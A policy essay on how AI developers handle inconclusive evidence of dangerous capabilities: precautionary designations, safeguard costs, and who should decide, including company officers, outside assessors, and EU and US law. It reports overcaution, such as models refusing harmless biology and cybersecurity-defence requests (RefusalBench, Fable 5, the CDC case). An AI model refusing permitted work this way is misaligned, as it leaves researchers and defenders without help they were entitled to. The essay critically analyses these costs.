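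The 2% threshold also determines how strong the evidence has to be. To skip the safeguards in the starting case, a developer that begins at even odds that its model is risky has to cut those odds 49-fold. On the figures from Kaur given earlier, two failed expert campaigns would be enough if they were independent, since each cuts the odds ninefold. But 520 harmless answers would fall far short if a risky model produces harmful output 0.1% of the time. A single harmful answer would only about double the odds if harmful output is rare, and half as common in acceptable models as in risky ones. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 could not have informed a decision that depended on whether p was above 2%, because the lowest possible answer was "<50% chance".

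A developer can also look for better evidence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends moving to more demanding tests when early results are inconclusive, and continuing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. A developer can do this and still be cautious by applying the safeguards in the meantime. In the starting case, with p at 10%, a perfect test would let the developer drop the safeguards nine times out of ten, so it would be worth at most 0.9 units. If the test cost more than that, the developer would do better to keep the safeguards and remain uncertain, as Anthropic in effect did with Claude Opus 4.

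### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the problem behind this rule inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison needs much better evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method or classifying an ambiguous sample.

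If Rudner and Douglas are right, a determination is partly a value judgment, even when the people making it think they are only reading the data. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, makes that judgment explicit by having evaluators set the highest failure rate they will tolerate before testing begins. If they will tolerate 10%, 29 trials without a failure are enough at 95% confidence. If they will tolerate only 0.1%, they need 2,995. Evaluators can use statistics to calculate the number of trials for either limit, but not to choose the limit. When a result doesn't meet the limit, the framework classifies the claim as "unresolved", which it distinguishes from safe.

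Testers' own choices affect the probability they report, which weakens the proposal that they report only a probability and leave the value judgment to whoever makes the decision. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey is the sort of early choice Douglas had in mind.

The stakes should affect how much evidence a developer requires, but not its estimate of what the model can do. The harm a biological weapon could cause is not evidence that a model can help make one. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023), a philosophy paper about what AI systems ought to believe, discusses a similar distinction and favours the view that stakes change the evidence a belief requires. Developers who write that a model is "treated as High" describe a precaution without claiming that the model has the capability, and shortening the phrase to "High" loses that distinction.

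### What the safeguards cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's early classifiers for blocking weapons-related content increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that these drawbacks had limited the practical use of that system. Their version first screens every conversation with a classifier that needs very little computing because it reuses the model's internal computations, and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing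 at about 1%. These are all Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that a developer can make safeguards much less burdensome with practice.

A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose that 0.5% of conversations are about professional biology, and that all wrongful refusals happen in those conversations. If 0.05% of all conversations were wrongly refused, the rate for professional biology would be 10%.

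*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse biologists' requests. It used 47 sets of three requests about protein design. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from a harmless human protein to one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin.

| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
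| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them had harmless targets. Opus 4.6 already refused all requests involving the most dangerous targets, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. On this test, the extra caution made Opus 4.7 less useful without making it safer, although it may also have become harder to trick, which the main comparison did not measure. Grok 4.20 came much closer to separating harmless requests from dangerous ones.

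A refusal can be especially disruptive when a model is running a long series of research steps, because the whole series may stop. But precautionary designations cannot fully account for these refusal rates, because models also refuse as a result of their ordinary training. The benchmark tested each company's product as a whole, so it could not separate the two causes.

Fable 5 is a clearer case, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch and sent them to a weaker model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported in July that users were complaining about blocked school-level questions. Physician Derya Unutmaz posted that he had given up on the model and that it would not list the top unanswered questions in cancer research. The model's notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally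 broad right now".

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that sends about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the alternative at launch was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. If so, blocking too much was the less disruptive precaution, because people who used the model for other work did not have to wait.

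The change also partly supports the argument that a developer can undo a false alarm. Biologists did not get the lost weeks back, and Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

Some of the people who lose access work on public health. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, a Digital Trends article about a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with work by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. For similar reasons, OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions. A false alarm can therefore do more than annoy users, and a developer that leaves such cases out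 of C will add safeguards too readily.

Security researchers have a similar problem, because defenders have to ask about attacks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. The study shows how badly models can judge a defender's intent, but it doesn't measure how much a precautionary designation for hacking hinders defenders, because these models came out before OpenAI's first one.

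Developers have since tried to reduce the burden on both groups. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because users may now search for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic also offers approved security workers broader access, but warns that its classifiers may still block approved work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers special access to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

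It isn't always possible to tell whether a block was a mistake. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That wording leaves open whether they intended any harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone seeking a weapon could ask many of the same questions. The block may have prevented the kind of misuse the safeguards are meant to stop, or it may only have hindered harmless research.

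### Protecting one company's models

The harm that safeguards avert also depends on what else an attacker could use. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a post on a researcher's blog (bede.im, 2026), describes putting a question about preparing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered it, and an expert graded two of their answers at 85%, above the 75% he gave Claude Opus 5. One harmless question doesn't show that open models would help as much with a weapon. But if half of all attackers could switch to an equally useful model, the 50 units of averted harm in the starting case would become 25, and p would have to be above 4% instead of 2%.

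A precaution achieves more if other developers take it too. Anthropic had planned to add safeguards when a model reached one of its thresholds, and had hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. When it replaced its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that its efforts to persuade others had mostly not worked. Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, and the laboratory trial with novices had not resolved the question. Anthropic had added safeguards to its own models, but it concluded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

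Under the decision rule, a company that puts p at 10% has good reason to add cheap safeguards to its own model. It has a much weaker case to make to a government that wants proof before imposing costs on everyone, or to a competitor that puts p at 1%. Definite evidence could change other developers' decisions as well as the company's own, so it is worth more than the earlier calculation suggests. A proper trial that persuaded three competitors to add safeguards might be worth running even if the company paying for it had already decided to add them.

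Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, so clearer test results might not have been enough. Its precaution did have some influence, since by Anthropic's account some other companies now use similar classifiers for biological weapons.

Some biosecurity specialists were more positive about early designation. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High "even without definitive evidence". She considers such precaution essential with new technologies, and argues that there is often little time to set up good rules for them. She also sees reason to expect the safeguards to work, because OpenAI had found that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which gives a company many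 chances to notice.

Teran and Anthropic can both be right, because she was judging how a developer should treat its own model, while Anthropic was judging whether that would persuade anyone else. They differ more on what happens next, since Teran hoped OpenAI's example would become standard practice, while Anthropic's experience suggests that an example without firm evidence has limited influence. She also praised OpenAI's example before anyone knew how the safeguards would perform. She asked how well they would resist determined users and how OpenAI would balance security against the needs of legitimate researchers, and the drawbacks described above show that the second question was a good one.

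### If every model gets the label

Critics of repeated precaution worry that it will weaken the warning. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, and Digital Trends notes that the GPT-5.6 family has the same designation. When a company gives all its leading models the same label, no one can use it to tell which of them is more dangerous. If nothing visibly bad happens for a year, people may also conclude that the company was exaggerating and pay less attention when it announces something worse.

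A developer that takes precautions whenever it sees more than a 2% chance that a model has crossed the capability threshold should expect most of its precautionary designations to be false alarms. If that chance averages 10% across ten designated models, about nine of them will be below the threshold. This many false alarms is not a sign of bad judgment when the safeguards impose little burden, though it can look like one.

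However, the safeguards work even if people ignore the label. A classifier blocks a dangerous request just as well on the tenth designated model as on the first. An unchanging label may also be accurate, because if one model has reached a threshold, its more capable successors probably have too. But the public and governments lose information, because they use the label to judge how worried to be. Developers could avoid much of that loss by publishing their estimate of p with each release, or at least by saying whether the evidence had become stronger since the last one. OpenAI did the opposite in biology when it quietly dropped its caveat about the evidence.

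### If the next level costs more

A company may be cautious only while the burden is small. Anthropic writes that it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs" to its operations, and that this may not hold for higher levels. As an example, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

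Higher costs can be a good reason to require more evidence. If the next level's safeguards cost 40 units and still avert 50 units of harm, a developer should add them only if p is above 80%. But the harm is usually greater at the next level too. If the safeguards would avert 2,000 units, the threshold falls back to 2%. To justify giving up caution, a developer therefore has to argue that the cost has grown faster than the harm the safeguards would prevent.

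Anthropic argues that one company may be unable to provide some safeguards alone. It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would have defeated their purpose. The argument is fair for safeguards nobody can build, but weaker for those a company could build by spending more or releasing later. OpenAI, for example, accepted delays over Astra before it had determined that the model was Critical.

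The cost of safeguards may also influence a company's estimate of p. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened when Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as over CB-1 but not CB-2. A company could make such a finding more credible by having staff record their estimate of p before anyone works out what the safeguards would cost.

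## Who should make the decision?

Even if staff record their estimate of the danger before anyone works out what safeguards would cost, the executives who then weigh the danger against the cost are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. Critics therefore want someone else to judge doubtful results, and Anthropic's own policy suggests that outsiders should eventually do so.

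### Who decides now

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer who applies the policy in these decisions also interprets it and proposes changes to it.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. Under the company's current policy, both must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway, so doubt about what a model can do does not require their approval.

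Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report after executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A critical review could embarrass the company into changing course, but under the policy neither the reviewers nor the Trust can overturn the finding. The Trust can elect directors and the board can replace the chief executive, but these would be drastic responses to a disagreement about a virology test.

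Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can also anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but reading weak evidence too optimistically isn't clearly a breach.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a determination and safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and safety practices across OpenAI. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, one condition was that this committee could require more safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own thresholds allowed the release. This formal power is stronger than that of Anthropic's Trust, and it applies to doubtful results. OpenAI does not appear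 to have announced any case in which the committee used it to overrule the executives.

| Who decides | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what follows | Nobody named in the policy, apart from the required vote on arguments about competitors |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | What to recommend | OpenAI's leadership |
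| OpenAI's leadership | Whether to accept the recommendation | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |

It is less clear how closely OpenAI follows this process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The company has not said publicly who decided in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the panel may not see all of them.

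### What the evidence shows, and how much risk to accept

To make a determination, someone has to estimate how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold, and someone has to decide how high that likelihood can be before stricter safeguards are necessary. These can be different people.

Estimating the risk requires biologists, security researchers and statisticians with good access to the model, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a company accepts a 10% chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon, most of the people in danger are not its customers or shareholders, and nobody has asked them. That is a reason for a public body to set the limit, even if it knows much less about virology than the company does.

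A disagreement about the estimate may not affect the decision. Suppose a company puts the probability at 5% and an outside expert puts it at 8%. If the limit is 2%, both estimates exceed it, so safeguards are needed either way. But if both say 5%, while the company would accept 10% and the public only 2%, more testing is unlikely to resolve the disagreement between the company and the public.

The disagreement over Anthropic's August Risk Report was largely about how much risk is acceptable. METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the automated AI research threshold. More careful measurement by either organisation could not settle whether "plausible" is enough to require a response.

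Testers' own choices affect the estimate, so they should explain those choices and report a range of probabilities instead of a single verdict. Common standards could also make different companies' estimates comparable. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Even with such standards, governments would have to decide how much risk to allow.

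### The developer decides and publishes its reasons

Letting developers decide, as they do now, has practical advantages. A developer's staff have worked with the model for months, know what went into its training and can run versions without safety training. They can also act quickly. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical. An outside body would probably not have had access to the model by then.

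Publishing the reasons lets other people find mistakes. Stein-Perlman could criticise OpenAI's conclusion about o3 because OpenAI had published the scores, and critics could question Anthropic's new definition of CB-2 because Anthropic publishes each version of its policy. The company also can't blame anyone else if its judgment is wrong.

The main weakness of letting developers judge their own results is the conflict of interest, which Anthropic has acknowledged. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic responded by making the consequences less severe, but it could instead have kept them and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

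Some defenders of Anthropic's earlier policy pointed out that the chief executive could not clear a model unless his staff had first argued that it was safely below the threshold. This does constrain him, but those staff work for him and know when he hopes to release the model.

Publication is also a limited check, because the company chooses what to test and what to redact. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, as saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Readers can criticise a report's reasoning, but they can't rerun its tests on a version of the model without safeguards. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could at least require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. This would add little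 burden, although the board also has a duty to the company.

### An independent assessor reviews

An outside reviewer can find problems that ordinary readers would miss, while the people who know the model best still make the decision. METR's review of the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on private documents and is the best example so far. A reviewer may also know more than the company about a specialised field such as virology.

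But the company can ignore the review. It also controls what the reviewer sees and sometimes, as in that pilot, whether the review is published. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes possible conflicts of interest and a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Researchers who test a model without an invitation can face legal problems, so participants in the workshop Freedom to Tinker covered wanted formal legal protection for them.

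An outside reviewer helps most when the developer has misread its evidence, and much less when good evidence doesn't exist, because independence does not improve the tests. A biology test that is saturated when the developer runs it will still be saturated when METR runs it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents.

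### The pledges on outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. OpenAI then published a plan. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, outside organisations will be able to do four kinds of work:

- Review OpenAI's arguments that a model is safe to train, use internally or release.
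- Check its most important safeguards.
- Assess models' capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement.
- Investigate serious incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

These assessments could last for weeks or months. OpenAI and the assessors would agree on the questions beforehand, and access would depend on legal, security and intellectual property limits. The third kind of work could give outsiders their own evidence about a near-threshold model, but none of these terms would let them stop a release.

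CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that in October it was still unsettled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute could harm the plan either way, because embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff.

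Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks this independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no technical standards for the auditors.

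On December 3, administration officials met the companies to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

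An auditor under the accord could still help with doubtful results. An auditor who checks whether a company's monitoring works should notice if its tests rarely detect dangerous capabilities. But the auditor assesses the controls, and the company still decides whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

### An independent assessor decides

Letting the assessor make the finding would deal with the conflict of interest more directly. Anthropic, which now makes these decisions itself, writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It expects this to happen through regulation or, sooner, through voluntary arrangements with auditors and standards bodies.

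Such a body would need independent funding. If the developer chooses and pays its assessor, it can look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of the mortgage investments they sold. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked who would pay for their work. If all developers paid a levy and a separate body distributed the money to assessors, assessors would depend less on favourable findings to win their next contract.

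An assessor also has a conflict of interest, less obvious than the developer's, that can make it too cautious. If it clears a dangerous model, people will blame it for any disaster that follows, but if it wrongly holds back a harmless one, few people will find out. The delay hurts the developer and its users, including researchers who might have used the model to develop a medicine.

Time is another problem, because some of OpenAI's outside assessments could take months, much longer than developers usually allow between the end of training and release. Assessors could start during training, but they would be testing an unfinished model and would need access to some of the company's most closely guarded systems. There are also few qualified assessors. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, and several companies may need them in the same month.

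These difficulties are easier to solve when estimating the risk than when setting the limit. A private organisation can become good at judging whether a model helps people make weapons. It is much harder to justify letting its unelected directors decide how much risk the public must accept.

### A public authority decides

A government can claim the authority to make the decision, and it can compel a company to hand over evidence. It can also apply the same rule to every developer at once, which would answer Anthropic's objection to making strict commitments alone.

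Governments have trouble hiring people who can judge the evidence. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that leading researchers at private companies could earn nearly $1 million a year, far more than the US AI Safety Institute could offer. A public body could hire outside assessors, but its staff would still need to know enough to question them.

A government may also have its own reasons to favour a release. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release, then endorsed corporate "self-policing" in September. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and "ensure that America continues to lead the World". The Force also has until early February 2027 to report on AI's risks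 and opportunities. An agency responsible for keeping the country ahead will face some of the same pressure as a company competing with its rivals. However, voters can remove a government, and courts can review an agency's decisions.

### What the law does about a doubtful result

The European Union comes closest to making doubt count against the developer. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define levels of risk and explain which it considers acceptable. It must then add a safety margin for sources of error in its assessment, such as weak elicitation, later improvements to the model, or ways around the safeguards. It can go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

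Suppose a company sets its limit at 60% on a biology test and adds a margin of 10 points. A model that scores 52% would be below the limit but inside the margin, so the company could not treat the score alone as reassuring. This resembles the margin in Anthropic's old rule. But the company still chooses the limit and the margin, and makes the decision itself.

The Code also generally requires independent evaluators to test the model. One exception is when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and cannot find any, in which case it must treat the lack of outside testing as a further source of uncertainty. The company decides what to do with the evaluators' evidence.

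Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model where necessary, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The burden of proof therefore depends on who is deciding. Under the Code, a developer should hold back if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. If it goes ahead anyway, the Commission needs fairly strong evidence to require new safeguards, and a finding that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out may not be enough.

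California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more of the decision to the company. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds and how they assess models against them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets no acceptable level of risk and no rule for what to conclude when the evidence is unclear. It bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest finding that a model had not reached a threshold would therefore usually be lawful, even if it later proved wrong. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

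A developer that wrote a cautious default into its framework would be legally bound to follow it until it published a change. But the document that binds a company may not be its best-known policy. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but is a separate document. GovAI notes that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Those documents are the place to start for readers who want to know what a regulator could enforce.

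New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state attorney general could then have argued in court that a company had been wrong to release a model on doubtful evidence. Later amendments brought the law close to California's approach, which relies on published frameworks and disclosure. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

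Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their effect on doubtful results will depend on what auditors can examine. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its framework will accept a weak finding if the company took the right steps to reach it. To change the finding, an auditor would need the authority to reassess the evidence.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have created state-licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. A certifying body could have refused a developer whose evidence was too weak, but the developer could still have released its model and accepted the legal risk.

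Most of these outsiders can check or criticise a developer's judgment, but they can't replace it.

| Outside check | Can it judge the evidence? | Can it override the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | No, only whether the company followed its procedures | No |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's planned assessors | Yes, on agreed questions | No |
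| Auditors under the White House accord | They check whether controls work | No |
| Evaluators under the EU Code | Yes, by testing the model | No |
| Certifiers under SB 813, as introduced | Yes | No, but they could withhold certification |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, if it meets the legal test |

### One case under four arrangements

The decision can depend on who makes each judgment, as a hypothetical case shows. A model scores slightly above its developer's cutoff on a biology test, and a small human trial is inconclusive. The developer's staff estimate a 15% probability that the model has crossed the dangerous capability threshold, while an outside assessor with the same evidence estimates 30%. The developer would add safeguards, which would take two months to build, only if the probability were above 20%. A public authority would require them above 5%.

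| Arrangement | Estimate | Limit | Result | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | 15% | 20% | Immediate release | Its executives or board |
| Assessor reviews | 15%, though the assessor publishes 30% | 20% | Immediate release, unless the review persuades the company | The same people, now under more pressure |
| Assessor decides, using the developer's limit | 30% | 20% | Safeguards first | The assessor |
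| Public authority decides | 15% or 30% | 5% | Safeguards first | The authority, or the politicians who set its limit |

In the third row, having someone else make the estimate changes the result only because the developer's limit lies between the two estimates. In the last row, the result is the same whichever estimate the authority uses. The developer could do all the testing and the public would still get the safeguards, as long as the developer reported its estimate honestly.

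The standard of proof can matter more than who applies it. Suppose the authority can intervene only if it shows a probability above 50% that the model has crossed the threshold. Neither estimate is that high, so the model is released without the safeguards. On this evidence, an independent public authority would be no stricter than the company, and it would be more lenient if the company changed its limit to 10%.

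A developer and an assessor could also share the decision, with safeguards required if either wants them. Suppose each would miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 36% of safe ones. That could be worthwhile when the safeguards are not burdensome. The developer could also act quickly, adding safeguards at once and letting the assessor decide later whether to remove them.

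The developer's and the assessor's mistakes would not be independent, because both would probably rely on the same few human trials and the same saturated tests. They would therefore often miss the same dangerous models. An assessor adds more protection if it has its own experts, designs its own tests and can examine the model before learning what the developer concluded.
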